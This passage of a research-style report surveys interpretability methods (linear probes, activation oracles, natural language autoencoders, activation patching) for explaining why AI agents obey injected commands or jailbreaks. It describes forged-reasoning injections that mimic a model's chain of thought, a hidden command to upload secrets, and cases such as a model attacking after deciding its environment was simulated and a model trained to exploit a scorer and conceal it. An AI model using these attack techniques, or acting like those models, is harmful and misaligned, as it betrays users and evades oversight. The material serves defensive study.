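|---|---|---|
| Qwen, reinforcement learning | 5.0 | 1.0 |
| Llama, reinforcement learning | 5.0 | 2.7 |
| Qwen, imitation | 4.8 | 4.1 |
| Llama, imitation | 4.9 | 2.5 |

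The paper concludes that models which can still recognise harm respond to reflection, while those trained by imitation barely do. That is true for Qwen, but the two Llama models improved by almost the same amount, so the ability to rate harm doesn't fully predict whether a reminder will work. The table also shows why the tester should question a copy, since asking a compliant model to think about safety can make it refuse.

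### Reports that do reflect the model's workings

Other experiments provide better evidence that models can report on themselves. In 2025, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic inserted the activation pattern for a concept into a model and asked whether it noticed an unusual thought. At the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the concept only about 20% of the time, but it almost never claimed to notice a concept when Lindsey had inserted nothing. The concept appeared nowhere in the text, so the model could not have inferred it from the conversation.

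A 2025 experiment by Plunkett and colleagues bears more directly on why a chatbot paid. They trained GPT-4o and a smaller version of it to choose between options such as flats, using preferences the researchers had set at random, such as how much each feature of a flat should count. The training examples contained only choices, yet the models could afterwards describe the preferences fairly accurately. Training them to give accurate descriptions improved their reports, including reports about other decisions. However, these preferences were stable and applied to many choices, while a single refund under pressure may depend on something the model can't describe in the same way.

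Developers can also train models to admit faults. In December 2025, OpenAI researchers described a method in which a version of GPT-5 follows its answer with a "confession" that lists any instructions it failed to follow. The reward for the confession depends only on its honesty, so admitting a fault doesn't lower the model's reward. In tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke its instructions and failed to confess in an average of 4.4% of cases. The method works best when the model can recognise what it did wrong. A model that has concluded that a real developer is a simulated character may honestly report no fault.

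An internal research model in Anthropic's September assessment, about as capable as Mythos 5, spent a long time testing whether the internet it could reach was real, and wrongly concluded that it was using a replica. It later recognised the mistake and stopped its attack. Unlike Mythos 5, it was willing to acknowledge that its reasoning had been biased when the investigators questioned it. But when they reran parts of the transcript, the model went on attacking in most of the new runs, so neither its decision to stop nor its later admission was a good guide to what it would usually do.

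## Reading the model's internal activations

A researcher who has a model's weights can record its activations during an attack and look for information that doesn't appear in its text, such as whether the model represents a line in a support ticket as data or as a command from the user. Linear probes are the most common way to interpret activations. They are simpler than having a second model describe the activations in words, and unlike experiments that alter activations, they don't change the model's behaviour.

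### How a linear probe works

Suppose the researcher wants to know whether a model represents a passage as user text or as tool text.

1. They collect passages and label each one "user" or "tool".
2. They run each passage through the model and save the activation of a chosen token at one layer.
3. They fit a classifier that gives high scores to the user passages and low scores to the tool passages.
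4. They test the classifier on passages that they did not use for fitting.

The classifier multiplies each number in the activation by a weight, adds up the results along with a constant, and converts the total into a probability:

z = w·h + b

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here h is the activation, w is the list of weights, b is the constant, and p is the probability that the passage is user text. Fitting means choosing w and b to minimise the average of −log(probability given to the correct label).

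This example uses activations with two numbers, though real ones contain thousands. Let w = (1.2, −0.8) and b = −0.5. A passage with activation (2.0, 0.5) has z = 2.4 − 0.4 − 0.5 = 1.5, so p is 0.82 and the probe classifies it as user text. A passage with activation (0.5, 1.5) has z = 0.6 − 1.2 − 0.5 = −1.1, so p is 0.25 and the probe classifies it as tool text.

Researchers often report a probe's performance as AUROC, the chance that it scores a random positive example above a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1.

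Probes should be tested on material that differs in kind from their training material. Dong and colleagues trained probes to detect whether the latest tool result contained an injection. The training set covered eight combinations of AgentDojo environment, attack and system prompt, and the test set covered 16 in which all three were new. AUROC ranged from 0.934 to 0.979 across eight open-weight models, the largest with 2.8 trillion weights. These figures are slightly optimistic, because the researchers reported results from the layer that did best on the test material. With few training examples, the probes did much better on the training material than on new material, and the gap narrowed as the researchers added examples.

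### What else a probe might be reading

A high probe score shows that the activations contain something that correlates with the label, which may not be the property the researcher had in mind. If all of the shop's attack conversations mention a supervisor and none of the controls do, a probe can separate the two groups by that word alone.

In *How Language Models Choose Sides*, Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026) measured how much of a probe's accuracy can come from such shortcuts. They gave Llama-3.1-8B conflicting instructions in the system prompt and the user's message, for example to answer in a data format or in plain prose. Their best probe used activations from before the model answered to predict which instruction it would follow, and was right 97% of the time on balanced data. But a classifier given only the type of conflict, the style of each message and which side made which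 demand reached 80%, so the probe should be compared with that figure rather than with the 50% expected from guessing. Shuffling the labels reduced the probe's accuracy to about 50%. This check is useful for finding mistakes in the procedure, but it can't reveal this kind of shortcut.

Better data can rule out particular shortcuts. Yu and colleagues used their prompts with and without quotation marks to train probes to distinguish commands the model should carry out from commands it should summarise. Their strictest test reversed the training prompts' link between quotation marks and role, so a probe that relied on punctuation would have failed. The probes still reached an AUROC of 0.924 for Qwen-2.5-7B and 0.918 for Llama-3.1-8B, while a classifier given only surface features such as length, position and punctuation scored 0.508. The activations evidently carry information about whether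 a command should be obeyed. However, both kinds of prompt were user messages in which the wording set the command's role, so the result doesn't show that models keep track of role tags.

Even a well-controlled probe may not find the direction in the activations that the model uses. Balp-Straffon and colleagues fitted three standard kinds of probe, with peak accuracies of 81%, 92% and 97%, and found that they pointed in very different directions. The average cosine similarity between pairs ranged from 0.02 to 0.30, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle.

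### The same text in every role

Ordinary conversations make poor training data for a probe that is meant to detect roles. User text carries a user tag but also tends to read like a question, and reasoning carries its own tag but also reads like notes. Ye and colleagues therefore took 250 passages of ordinary web text and wrapped each one in the tags for all five roles, producing 1,250 sequences per model. The wording was identical in every role, and random filler kept position from giving the role away, so the probe could learn only the tag's effect on the activations. With five roles, the probe computes a score z for each role r and converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

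P(r) = e^(z_r) / Σ e^(z_s), summed over all roles s

The paper calls the probability of the user role "userness", that of the tool role "toolness" and that of the reasoning role "CoTness" (CoT stands for chain of thought). The researchers accepted a probe only if it also identified roles in real conversations, which it had not seen in training.

The researchers first examined a conversation with gpt-oss-20b, a small open-weight model from OpenAI, about growing tomatoes. With the correct tags, the model's reasoning averaged 85% CoTness, compared with 3% for the user's text and 5% for the model's answers. When the researchers removed every tag, the reasoning still averaged 83%. When they put the whole conversation inside user tags, the reasoning averaged 85% CoTness and only 2% userness.

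They then took users' messages from 200 real conversations and placed them inside tool tags, where a command hidden in a web page would appear:

| Model | Userness, correct tag | Userness, tool tag | Toolness, tool tag |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.7% | 87.6% | 9.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 88.2% | 85.2% | 10.1% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 88.1% | 78.7% | 18.2% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 83.6% | 75.7% | 19.5% |

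The tag raised toolness by only 6 to 15 percentage points. If the models went by the tag, toolness would be close to 100%. Ye and colleagues call this role confusion, where text that sounds like a trusted role gets that role's authority.

Position can be a misleading cue, as style can. In gpt-oss-20b, text near the start of the input registered as system text even without a tag, while a genuine system message placed 100 tokens in averaged about 5% "systemness". This may help explain why models sometimes ignore system prompts. In 160 conflicts between system and user instructions, the ratio of systemness to userness predicted which instruction the model would follow with an AUROC of 0.74, compared with 0.59 for a prediction based on token count.

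The method works better on some models than on others. In their online write-up, Ye and colleagues report that every model they tested clearly separated user text from the assistant's answers, but fewer had a distinct linear signal for reasoning. The signal in gpt-oss-20b was unusually clean, and much of the detailed evidence comes from that model.

### Forged reasoning

If a model identifies its own reasoning by style, an attacker should be able to forge it. Ye and colleagues had another model write short passages in the style of the target's reasoning, each concluding that a harmful request was allowed. They added these passages to 313 harmful requests and sent the results to six OpenAI models, which had complied with at most 4% of the requests without the passages. Success rates rose to more than 80% for the two gpt-oss models and o4-mini, and to 17% to 52% for three versions of GPT-5.

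The argument in the forgery hardly mattered. Absurd justifications, such as that the user was wearing a green shirt, succeeded 60% of the time, and plausible ones 63%. Style mattered a great deal. When the researchers had the forgeries rewritten in ordinary prose with the same argument, success fell from 61% to 10%. They also changed individual features of the style:

| Change to the forged reasoning | CoTness | Attack success rate |
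|---|---|---|
| None | 79% | 61% |
| "We" and "us" replaced | 75% | 58% |
| The phrase "The user" replaced | 65% | 42% |
| Clipped sentences turned into standard prose | 42% | 26% |
| All reasoning style removed | 20% | 10% |

(The paper attributes the table's figures to gpt-oss-20b, although the first and last success rates match its averages for all six models.)

The forgeries also worked on agents. The researchers asked each model to summarise a web page that contained a hidden command to upload a file of secrets. The command alone succeeded 26% of the time on gpt-oss-20b and at most 2% of the time on five other models. With forged reasoning added, it succeeded 56% to 70% of the time.

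### Whether confusion causes the attack to succeed

Across 626 attacks with forged reasoning, 9% succeeded in the group with the lowest CoTness and 90% in the group with the highest. But these attacks included both the original forgeries and their rewritten versions, so the trend partly repeats the finding that rewriting the forgeries makes them fail.

In a second experiment, Ye and colleagues avoided this problem by placing the same upload command inside 212 different frames. Some frames stated that the text came from the user or from a tool, some imitated the tag formats of other models, and some gave no hint of a role. The researchers ran 1,000 attacks on gpt-oss-20b and measured the userness of the command's tokens. The success rate rose from 2% in the group with the lowest userness to 70% in the group with the highest. Frames that named the user as the source made up 24% of the total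 but all of the top 5% by userness. A regression that also accounts for the role each frame claimed implies that an extra 10 percentage points of userness multiplied the odds of success by about 1.8.

Yu and colleagues found a similar link. They computed the direction in the model's activations that separated commands it was meant to obey from commands it was meant to summarise, then applied that direction unchanged to 192 AgentDojo runs, half of which had ended in a successful attack. In the early layers it did little better than chance at separating successful attacks from failed ones, but at layer 24 its AUROC was 0.835.

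Gupta and Tembey (2026), in *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, compared several kinds of internal signal on two newer models, Qwen3.6-35B and Gemma-4-26B. They used 2,000 attacks per model and measured how well each signal separated successful and failed attacks from the same 1,000 harmless controls. This table gives the AUROC for three of the signals:

| Signal | Qwen, successful attacks | Qwen, failed attacks | Gemma, successful attacks | Gemma, failed attacks |
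|---|---|---|---|---|
| Systemness of the outside text | 0.822 | 0.631 | 0.802 | 0.757 |
| Presence of an injection | 0.637 | 0.898 | 0.821 | 0.980 |
| Shift of attention from the task to the outside text | 0.949 | 0.691 | 0.887 | 0.636 |

Attention here means how heavily the model draws on each passage when it computes the next token. The role probe and the attention measure detected successful attacks better than failed ones, while the probe for the presence of an injection detected failed attacks better. A blatant injection may be easy both to detect and to refuse. A positive result from that probe is therefore not evidence that the model is about to obey the injection.

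The researchers strengthened some failed attacks by adding a line that presented the hidden instruction as authoritative, and this line could have raised systemness directly. The strengthened attacks made up 41% of the successes against Gemma but only 7% against Qwen. Since the role probe's tendency to score successful attacks higher was stronger on Qwen, the added line can't be the whole explanation.

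None of this proves that role confusion makes the attacks work. Mogford, who tests AI systems for weaknesses professionally, repeated parts of the forged-reasoning work on gpt-oss-20b with 16 harmful requests. The main results pointed in the same direction, but CoTness no longer predicted success among forgeries in the same style. About 95% of the difference in activations between the original and rewritten forgeries lay outside the directions that the role probes measure. Mogford suggests that the probe may be like a thermometer, which can show who is ill but doesn't affect the illness. Attempts to test this by altering activations were inconclusive.

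One of the paper's authors, replying as charlescye, agreed that the probe's directions measure the confusion without being its cause. The reply also conceded that the rewriting experiment is hard to interpret because rewriting changes many things at once. The causal claim rests mainly on the experiment with the fixed command, and the argument works by elimination:

- Success can't have raised userness, because the researchers measured userness before the model responded.
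- A third factor behind both would have to vary with the real tags when the content stays the same, respond to false claims about the source, and influence compliance.
- Anything that meets all of these conditions is either role perception or part of it.

This argument assumes that the frames affect success only through the perceived role. A frame that imitates a chat header might also make the command stand out from the rest of the page, and one that looks like a line of data might make the command seem like something to quote. Role confusion is still the most natural explanation for the trend, but the experiment can't show how much of the rise from 2% to 70% it explains.

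### Evidence from newer models

In *I Think, Therefore I Attack*, Illendula, Livingston and colleagues (2026) tested forged reasoning on more recent open-weight models. They asked agents running on MiniMax-M2.5 and GLM-5.2 to summarise a business document with one of two malicious tasks hidden in it. They wrote three versions of each task: one as ordinary instructions, one in the style of the target model's own reasoning, and one in the style of the other model's reasoning. They tested each version with and without thinking tags, the markers that normally enclose a model's reasoning, and ran each combination 50 times.

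The ordinary instructions never succeeded. Text in MiniMax's own style with thinking tags succeeded against MiniMax in 42% of runs on one task and 50% on the other. GLM-5.2 was more resistant, with rates of 16% and 0% for text in its own style. The agents also warned the user less often about the forgeries than about the ordinary instructions. MiniMax's final answer did not mention the injection in about 70% of runs when the text was in its own style with tags, compared with 2% for the ordinary instructions.

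These results support the idea that style affects how models treat text, but they suggest that tags matter more than they appeared to in the gardening conversation. Without the tags, success against MiniMax fell to 8% and 10%, but in gpt-oss-20b, removing them barely changed the CoTness of text that already sounded like reasoning. In a separate test that used short forged thoughts to request protected customer data, tags raised the success rate from 3.8% to 13.4% on GLM-5.3-Flash but made no clear difference on Qwen3.8-Flash-Next.

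Illendula and colleagues didn't measure activations, so they can't say whether the target model internally treated the forgeries as reasoning. They also acknowledge a confound in their comparison of styles. The text in the target's own style came from a trace the target wrote when asked to carry out the task, so it contained the target's plan as well as its style.

### Perceiving roles or memorising attacks

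Ye and colleagues use their findings to explain why models score almost perfectly on standard tests of prompt injection, yet skilled people who keep adapting their attacks nearly always get through. They describe two ways a model could resist a command hidden in a web page. With role perception, the model recognises the text as tool output, which has no authority, and ignores the command however the attacker words it, so this defence would still work against new attacks. With attack memorisation, the model recognises a familiar pattern from its training, such as a request to upload a file of secrets, and would fail when an attacker found a new approach. Ye and colleagues conclude that current models rely on memorisation.

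The researchers have strong evidence that models perceive roles unreliably. User text kept most of its userness under a tool tag in all four models, and forged reasoning, which was new at the time, worked on models that had resisted the plain command. The evidence for memorisation is weaker because it is indirect. The researchers didn't measure how closely each attack resembled the models' training data, and a model could also resist for other reasons, such as noticing that uploading a file has nothing to do with summarising a page.

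The experiment with the fixed command counts against a pure memorisation account. The command was equally familiar in every frame, yet it succeeded 2% of the time when its userness was lowest and 70% when it was highest. If userness measures perceived role, perceived role affected resistance. The evidence better supports the view that models use roles to decide what to obey, but infer those roles partly from cues that attackers can control.

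Some failures also seem to happen after the model has detected the attack. Dong and colleagues used an automated attacker to rewrite injections until they succeeded against Qwen3-8B and Gemma-4-31B. Their probes still detected these injections without retraining, with AUROCs of 0.999 and 0.992. Gupta and Tembey summarise another analysis by Dong and colleagues, in which the probe correctly flagged an injection at 634 points in Qwen3-8B's runs. In 47% of these cases, the model explicitly recognised the risk and still took no defensive action. Role confusion could contribute to such failures, since a model might detect something suspicious and still give the text too much authority. But better role perception alone might not fix them.

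A more direct test would vary userness and familiarity separately. Researchers could write some commands that resemble well-known attacks and others that don't, and put each in frames that produce high and low userness. If models resisted only the familiar commands, whatever the frame, that would support memorisation. If they also resisted unfamiliar commands when userness was low, that would support role perception.

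The distinction affects how developers fix the problem. Ye and colleagues report that the leading closed models now mostly resist forged reasoning, apparently because they have learned to discount text that doesn't resemble their own reasoning. The researchers worry that a model trained this way may also stop acting on its genuine reasoning, which would make its traces a less reliable guide to its behaviour.

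### Predicting whether a jailbreak will work

Researchers can also train a probe to predict whether an attack will succeed. For *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2025) assembled 10,800 jailbreak attempts from 300 harmful requests and 35 attack methods, including role-play, misspelling and long series of examples. They ran the attempts on five open-weight models with roughly 3 to 8 billion weights, and an automated judge labelled each answer. The probes used the activation at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything.

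When the training and test sets contained the same attack methods, the probes predicted whether an attack would succeed with more than 80% accuracy on three models and at least 70% on the other two. For each of the ten most successful methods, the researchers then trained a probe without that method and tested the probe on it. Average accuracy for the linear probes fell to between 41% and 79%, depending on the model, and was below 50% for two of the five. More flexible, non-linear probes did no better overall.

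Kirch and colleagues conclude that different jailbreaks work through different internal features. This is plausible because a misspelled request and a role-play scenario may weaken refusal in different ways. But accuracy also depends on the probe's cut-off, the score above which it predicts success. A new attack method could shift all the scores, so that the probe still ranks attempts well but its cut-off is in the wrong place. Reporting AUROC, which doesn't depend on a cut-off, would have helped distinguish between the two explanations. The researchers also note that a universal feature might exist in a form their probes couldn't detect.

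Dong and colleagues' probes transferred far better, partly because their task was easier. They detected whether an injection was present, whereas Kirch and colleagues' probes had to predict whether an attack would work. When Dong and colleagues trained probes for both tasks on Qwen3-8B, AUROC on new material was 0.959 to 0.976 for detecting an injection and 0.825 to 0.891 for predicting its success, according to Gupta and Tembey. A shop that wants to use a probe to warn of improper refunds should therefore leave whole types of false claim out of the training data and check whether the probe still predicts the refunds those claims produce.

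## Translating activations into words

A researcher has to choose in advance which property a probe will detect. Suppose the shop's chatbot paid the £180 because it represented the customer as a member of staff. Probes for role or for injected text would miss this, and a researcher would train a probe for it only if they already suspected it. An activation verbaliser is a second language model trained to describe activations, or answer questions about them, in ordinary language. The researcher can ask it an open question, such as how the chatbot represents the customer. It works from activations recorded during the run, so it doesn't rely on the chatbot's self-report.

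*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from Anthropic's audit of Claude Opus 4.6. Early versions of the model sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. Descriptions of the activations mentioned the other language well before the model switched to it, as if the model had inferred that English was not the user's first language. This led the researchers to faulty training examples in which the prompt had been translated into English but the reply had not. They would have had little reason to train a probe for the user's supposed native language beforehand.

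### Activation oracles

An activation oracle answers the tester's questions about a set of activations. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, built theirs by giving copies of the target models further training. Using one takes four steps:

1. Run the target model on a prompt and save the activations of some tokens at one layer.
2. Write a prompt for the oracle that contains the layer number, one placeholder token for each saved activation, and a question.
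3. After the oracle's second layer, add the saved activations to the oracle's own activations at the placeholders.
4. Let the oracle write its answer.

The third step uses this formula:

h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v/‖v‖

Here h is the oracle's own activation at a placeholder, v is the saved activation, and ‖ ‖ denotes a vector's length. The formula rescales v to the length of h, so activations from different layers enter the oracle at a similar strength.

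The researchers trained the oracles on about a million examples of three tasks: answering questions about a conversation's system prompt, answering yes-or-no questions about a text (such as whether a review was positive), and predicting up to 20 tokens before or after the passage that the activations came from. None of these tasks involves explaining a decision, so a tester who asks why the chatbot paid is relying on the oracle to generalise.

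Oracles generalise to some extent. One test used 20 models trained to hint at a secret word without ever stating it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method of reading activations.

### Predictive concept decoders

An oracle gives an answer without showing which parts of the activations led to it. Huang, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Concept Decoders*, tried to make the answer traceable by splitting the job between two components. An encoder reduces each activation to a short list of active concepts, and a decoder answers the question from that list alone:

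a′ = W₂ · TopK(W₁ · a + b)

Here, a is the activation of one token. W₁ and b turn it into scores for 32,768 concepts, TopK sets all but the 16 highest scores to zero, and W₂ converts the result into input for the decoder. The encoder never receives the question, so it has to keep information that is useful for many questions.

Training has two stages. In the first, the researchers split web text into groups of three consecutive 16-token segments. The target model, Llama-3.1-8B, reads the first two segments, and the decoder learns to predict the third from the concepts active in the second. In the second stage, they freeze the encoder and train the decoder to answer questions about what the target assumes about a user, such as whether the user is married. A separate automated process labels each concept based on the texts in which it is most active.

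Huang and colleagues tested whether the decoder could identify what a jailbroken model was about to do. They applied three known jailbreak templates to 50 harmful actions that the model normally refuses, and kept the combinations that worked within ten attempts. They gave the decoder the activations from the jailbreak prompt, without the model's response, and asked it variants of "What is the assistant thinking about right now?" An automated judge recorded whether the answer showed awareness of the harmful action.

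For comparison, the researchers questioned Llama itself, either in the first person, by continuing the jailbroken conversation, or in the third person, by giving it a transcript and asking it to explain what had happened. They ran both versions with and without the harmful response.

The decoder did better on average, but the results varied widely between templates. On the template that disguised the request as a dream, the decoder's answers showed awareness 50% of the time, while every other method stayed below 30%. On another template, removing the decoder's limit of 16 concepts more than tripled its score.

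The comparison gave the decoder an advantage because the third-person reader was the same small model that the jailbreak had just fooled. A stronger model might well have named the harmful action from the transcript. The study also included only successful jailbreaks, so the results don't show whether the decoder's answers differ when an attack fails.

In a second case, Llama refused 50 plainly harmful requests, typically citing the user's safety. The researchers asked the decoder whether the assistant was more concerned about the user or itself, and about half of the answers mentioned legal liability. In 48 of the 50 refusals, one of the most active concepts had a label that included "mentions of legal or formal contexts".

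This is weak evidence that liability caused the refusals. The question itself suggested self-interest, and the concept's label also covers full stops and references to future events, so the concept might be active in many ordinary prompts. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the reason for a refusal is hard to test directly.

They had better evidence in a similar case, in which Llama's output wrongly gave 9.11 as larger than 9.9. Times and dates appeared in about 30% of the decoder's answers, and earlier research had shown that suppressing neurons related to dates corrects the error. Nobody had run an equivalent test by suppressing neurons related to liability.

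### Natural language autoencoders

A natural language autoencoder describes an activation without needing a specific question. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues train two modified copies of the target model together, a verbaliser and a reconstructor. The verbaliser receives an activation in place of a token and writes a description of up to about 500 tokens. The reconstructor then predicts the activation from the description alone. The verbaliser's reward increases as the reconstructor's error decreases.

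Exact copies of the target produce nonsense at first, so both components start by learning from summaries that Claude Opus 4.5 wrote of the text leading up to each activation. A penalty then discourages the verbaliser from drifting too far from that style. The researchers measure success as the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − (average squared error of the reconstructions) / (average squared distance of the activations from their mean)

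A system that always guessed the mean activation would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. Autoencoders for three Claude models scored 0.6 to 0.8, but the score doesn't measure whether their descriptions are true.

The method has done well in audits. In one test, AI agents investigated a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that researchers had trained to exploit known flaws in a scoring system and to hide that it was doing so. Agents with the autoencoder could identify the root cause without seeing the training data, which they could not do reliably with earlier tools.

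Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also argue that an unprompted description is stronger evidence than an answer. If a tester asks an oracle whether the chatbot took the customer for a member of staff, the oracle's answer could be a guess based on the question. Such a guess can't explain a description that mentions staff unprompted.

### Does the description only restate the prompt?

Activations contain a lot of information about the text that produced them, so a verbaliser could answer questions by recovering the prompt from them. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) found that on some standard tests, a model given only the input text matched or beat verbalisers. The jailbreak study is open to the same objection, since its decoder could have named the harmful action by recovering the prompt.

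Karvonen, Chua and colleagues tested whether oracles can report information that isn't in the prompt. They trained target models on facts about 100 invented people, then gave the models a prompt that contained only a name. When asked about details such as the person's favourite food, the oracles were right about 14% of the time on open-weight models, compared with 5% for untrained copies, and 35% of the time on Claude Haiku 3.5. Oracles can therefore report such information, but on this test they usually failed to.

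Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, asked Qwen3-8B to judge a blogger's age, the period of a book and the native language of an essay's author. For almost all of 32 wordings of the question, the model was more accurate reading descriptions of its own activations than reading the text. But Claude Opus 4.8 did much better than Qwen from the text alone, so a tester who can have a strong model read the text may gain little from the descriptions.

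The most demanding test, in *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026), is whether verbalisers help to predict the effect of editing a prompt. An AI investigator looked for odd behaviour in real conversations and ran 5 to 15 experiments on each case. In one case, Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 answers. When the investigator renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error appeared in 1 of 30.

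Claude Opus 4.8 read each conversation and estimated whether a proposed edit would change the behaviour. Its estimates were no more accurate with an activation oracle, an autoencoder or an older tool that splits activations into labelled features than with the transcript alone. Using GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro instead of Claude gave similar results, as did an overnight search for better prompts and settings. The tools sometimes revealed something useful, but misled the model often enough to cancel the benefit.

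### Identifying a state without explaining it

In the same study, the autoencoder's descriptions usually mentioned both the feature that the edit would change and the behaviour in question, but they stated that one caused the other for only 0.6% of the edits that worked. Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that the training objective allows this. A description such as "a customer disputes a refund for a coffee machine" might be enough to reconstruct the activation, but it doesn't show whether the claim of approval affected the decision.

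In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) tested how much the reconstruction depends on the details in the descriptions. Dingeto took descriptions from a published autoencoder for Qwen-2.5-7B, replaced one specific claim at a time with a false one, and measured whether the reconstruction got worse. The original descriptions scored 0.84 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, but the test found that the reconstruction depended on only about 2% of the 1,517 claims. The true share is probably higher, because the method is insensitive. In a related check, a topic that the activation was known to encode was detected only 28% of the time.

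Dingeto also found that the two components can develop a private code. In a small artificial setting where the facts were known, all five standard training runs produced false wording that the reconstructor relied on. A reconstructor trained separately mostly ignored this wording. Full-sized autoencoders show less sign of a code. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased descriptions, shuffled their points and translated them into French, the reconstructions got only slightly worse.

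A private code also fails to explain the results in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026). For each model tested, Denamganaï used a language model to help write short, true accounts of about 95 real conversations. The language model then changed one or two claims in each account to create false versions. A judge model had to pick out the true account using either the autoencoder's descriptions or the transcript. The score is 0% if this evidence helps no more than evidence from an unrelated conversation, and 100% if the judge is always right. The descriptions scored 12% for Qwen2.5-7B and about 25% for Gemma-3-12B, while the transcript scored 92% to 100%. The descriptions were much better for identifying which conversation an activation came from.

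An activation oracle scored 19%, but Denamganaï gave it only a generic request to describe the text and mainly used a layer it had not been trained on. It might have done better with specific questions.

A tester who already has the transcript doesn't need a verbaliser to recover facts from it. Denamganaï therefore also tested whether a verbaliser could reveal that a hint in the prompt had caused the model's answer, which the transcript leaves open. A linear probe could find this information in both models' activations, but the autoencoders' descriptions never mentioned the hint.

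Bazzani and Mossing tried to improve the descriptions with an autoencoder that reads activations from several layers and earlier tokens. A short final stage of training rewards true claims and penalises false ones. Checkable claims became considerably more accurate, but the autoencoder got no better at detecting the influence of a hint. They suggest that activations may contain little information about what the model would have done without the hint. Denamganaï's probe is evidence against this as a general explanation, though the two studies used different models and hints.

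### Missing concepts

A description can also leave out something that the activations clearly contain. In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, Bersia and Gaintseva (2026) found that training an oracle on the model under investigation can create such a blind spot. They trained copies of Qwen3-8B to hide one of five secret words, then trained oracles on the activations of those copies.

| Oracle trained on | Secret word named exactly |
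|---|---|
| The original model | 94% |
| A model hiding a different word | 71% |
| A model hiding the same word | 35% |

These figures are for models that gave helpful hints and whose secret-word training included no other data. Models trained to refuse all questions about the word were harder for every oracle, and the differences were smaller. A probe could still find the word inside the oracles that failed to name it, so the information had reached the oracle but was missing from its answer.

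The text an autoencoder produces also depends on which layer it reads. In the audit of the altered Haiku 3.5, the text from autoencoders trained on a later layer never mentioned the scoring system, although it did mention some of the habits the model had learned in order to exploit it. Bazzani and Mossing's autoencoder recovered some secret words more often when it could read several layers.

An oracle's "No" may be unreliable. In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) report that oracles built on Qwen often answer "No" whatever the question. On a test for sycophancy, the original oracle's answers were 50% accurate, the same as guessing, but the relative probabilities of "Yes" and "No" separated the cases with an AUROC of 0.83. The researchers also improved the oracle, mainly by training it on questions that are hard to answer from the text alone.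 Its score on their benchmark, where 0 is chance, rose from 0.244 to 0.435. It also invented fewer details, but they warn that it still invents them frequently.

### What a description must pass

Suppose a verbaliser describes the customer as a member of staff. The tester should treat this as a hypothesis, and rely on it as an explanation of the refund only if it passes five checks:

1. **The transcript alone doesn't suggest it.** As with a self-report, the tester puts the same question to a strong model that sees only the transcript. If it gives the same answer, the verbaliser may be inferring it from the text too.
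2. **It recurs.** The idea should appear in repeated samples, at neighbouring tokens and in answers to differently worded questions, including ones that don't mention staff. In Bauer and colleagues' secret-word test, single answers were right 46.6% of the time. Keeping only the cases where at least eight of ten samples agreed raised this to 94.3%, but left just 19.4% of the cases.
3. **It changes with the conversation.** If the descriptions mention staff just as often when the customer makes no claim of approval, the idea can't explain why the claim led to more refunds.
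4. **Another method finds it.** The tester can train a probe on conversations with staff and with customers, then apply it to the attack. A good reconstruction score doesn't count, because a false description can earn one.
5. **Changing it changes the decision.** If the customer states that they don't work for the shop and the chatbot pays just as often, the explanation is probably wrong. If refunds fall, the tester still has to rule out other effects of the added sentence, which may require altering the activations directly.

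Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried a version of the fifth check on a rhyme. In a description, they changed "rabbit" to "mouse" and adjusted related words. They then converted both versions into activations and added the difference between them to the model's own activations. The steering worked about half the time. In another test, they changed "reward" to "penalty" in descriptions of a task, and the model more often gave the answer the user had asked for. Šekrst and Geld accept that this connects the internal state to the choice, but point out that the edit may work like an extra instruction, so the state need not be a belief about rewards.

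These checks don't apply when a description doesn't mention something. Before concluding that the chatbot never mistook the customer for a staff member, the tester should run conversations in which it clearly makes that mistake and measure how often the verbaliser's descriptions mention it.

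## Changing activations to find what controls the decision

Suppose a probe shows that when the shop's chatbot paid the £180, it represented the customer's claim of approval as an instruction from the shop. That representation may have caused the payment, or it may have played no part. A researcher with the model's weights can test this by changing the activation partway through the run and checking whether the chatbot still pays.

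### How patching works

Patching copies an activation from one run, the donor, into another, the recipient. In the refund case, the steps would be:

1. Run the attack many times and separate the runs in which the chatbot paid from those in which it declined.
2. Choose a layer and a token, usually the last token before the chatbot answers.
3. Average the activations there over the runs in which it declined. This average is the donor state.
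4. Rerun a conversation in which the chatbot paid, and replace its activation at the chosen layer and token with the donor state.
5. Let the model continue, and record whether it still pays.
6. Repeat this for the other paying runs, and then for other layers.

The flip rate is the share of runs that ended in a refund without the patch but don't with it. Some decisions will change by chance when the temperature is above zero, so the researcher should either set it to zero or also rerun the conversations without a patch to measure how often that happens.

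Replacing the whole activation also replaces information about the topic, the tone and much else. To test a single property, the researcher can replace only the part of the activation that lies along one direction:

h′ = h + [v · (h_D − h)] v

Here h is the recipient's activation, h_D is the donor's, and v is a direction of length 1, such as the one that separates instructions from data. With v = (0.6, 0.8), h = (1, 2) and h_D = (3, 1), the donor differs from the recipient by (2, −1). The part of that difference along v is 1.2 − 0.8 = 0.4, so the patched activation h′ is h + 0.4v = (1.24, 2.32). It has the donor's value along v and is otherwise the same as h. Steering is a simpler method that adds a multiple of v to the activation without using a donor.

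A high flip rate means little without controls, because a large enough change to an activation can derail a model. Researchers therefore repeat the experiment with other donors:

| Control donor | What a flip rate as high as the real patch's would mean |
|---|---|
| Random change of the same size | Any disturbance this large alters the decision |
| Average of harmless conversations | Removing the traces of the attack is enough |
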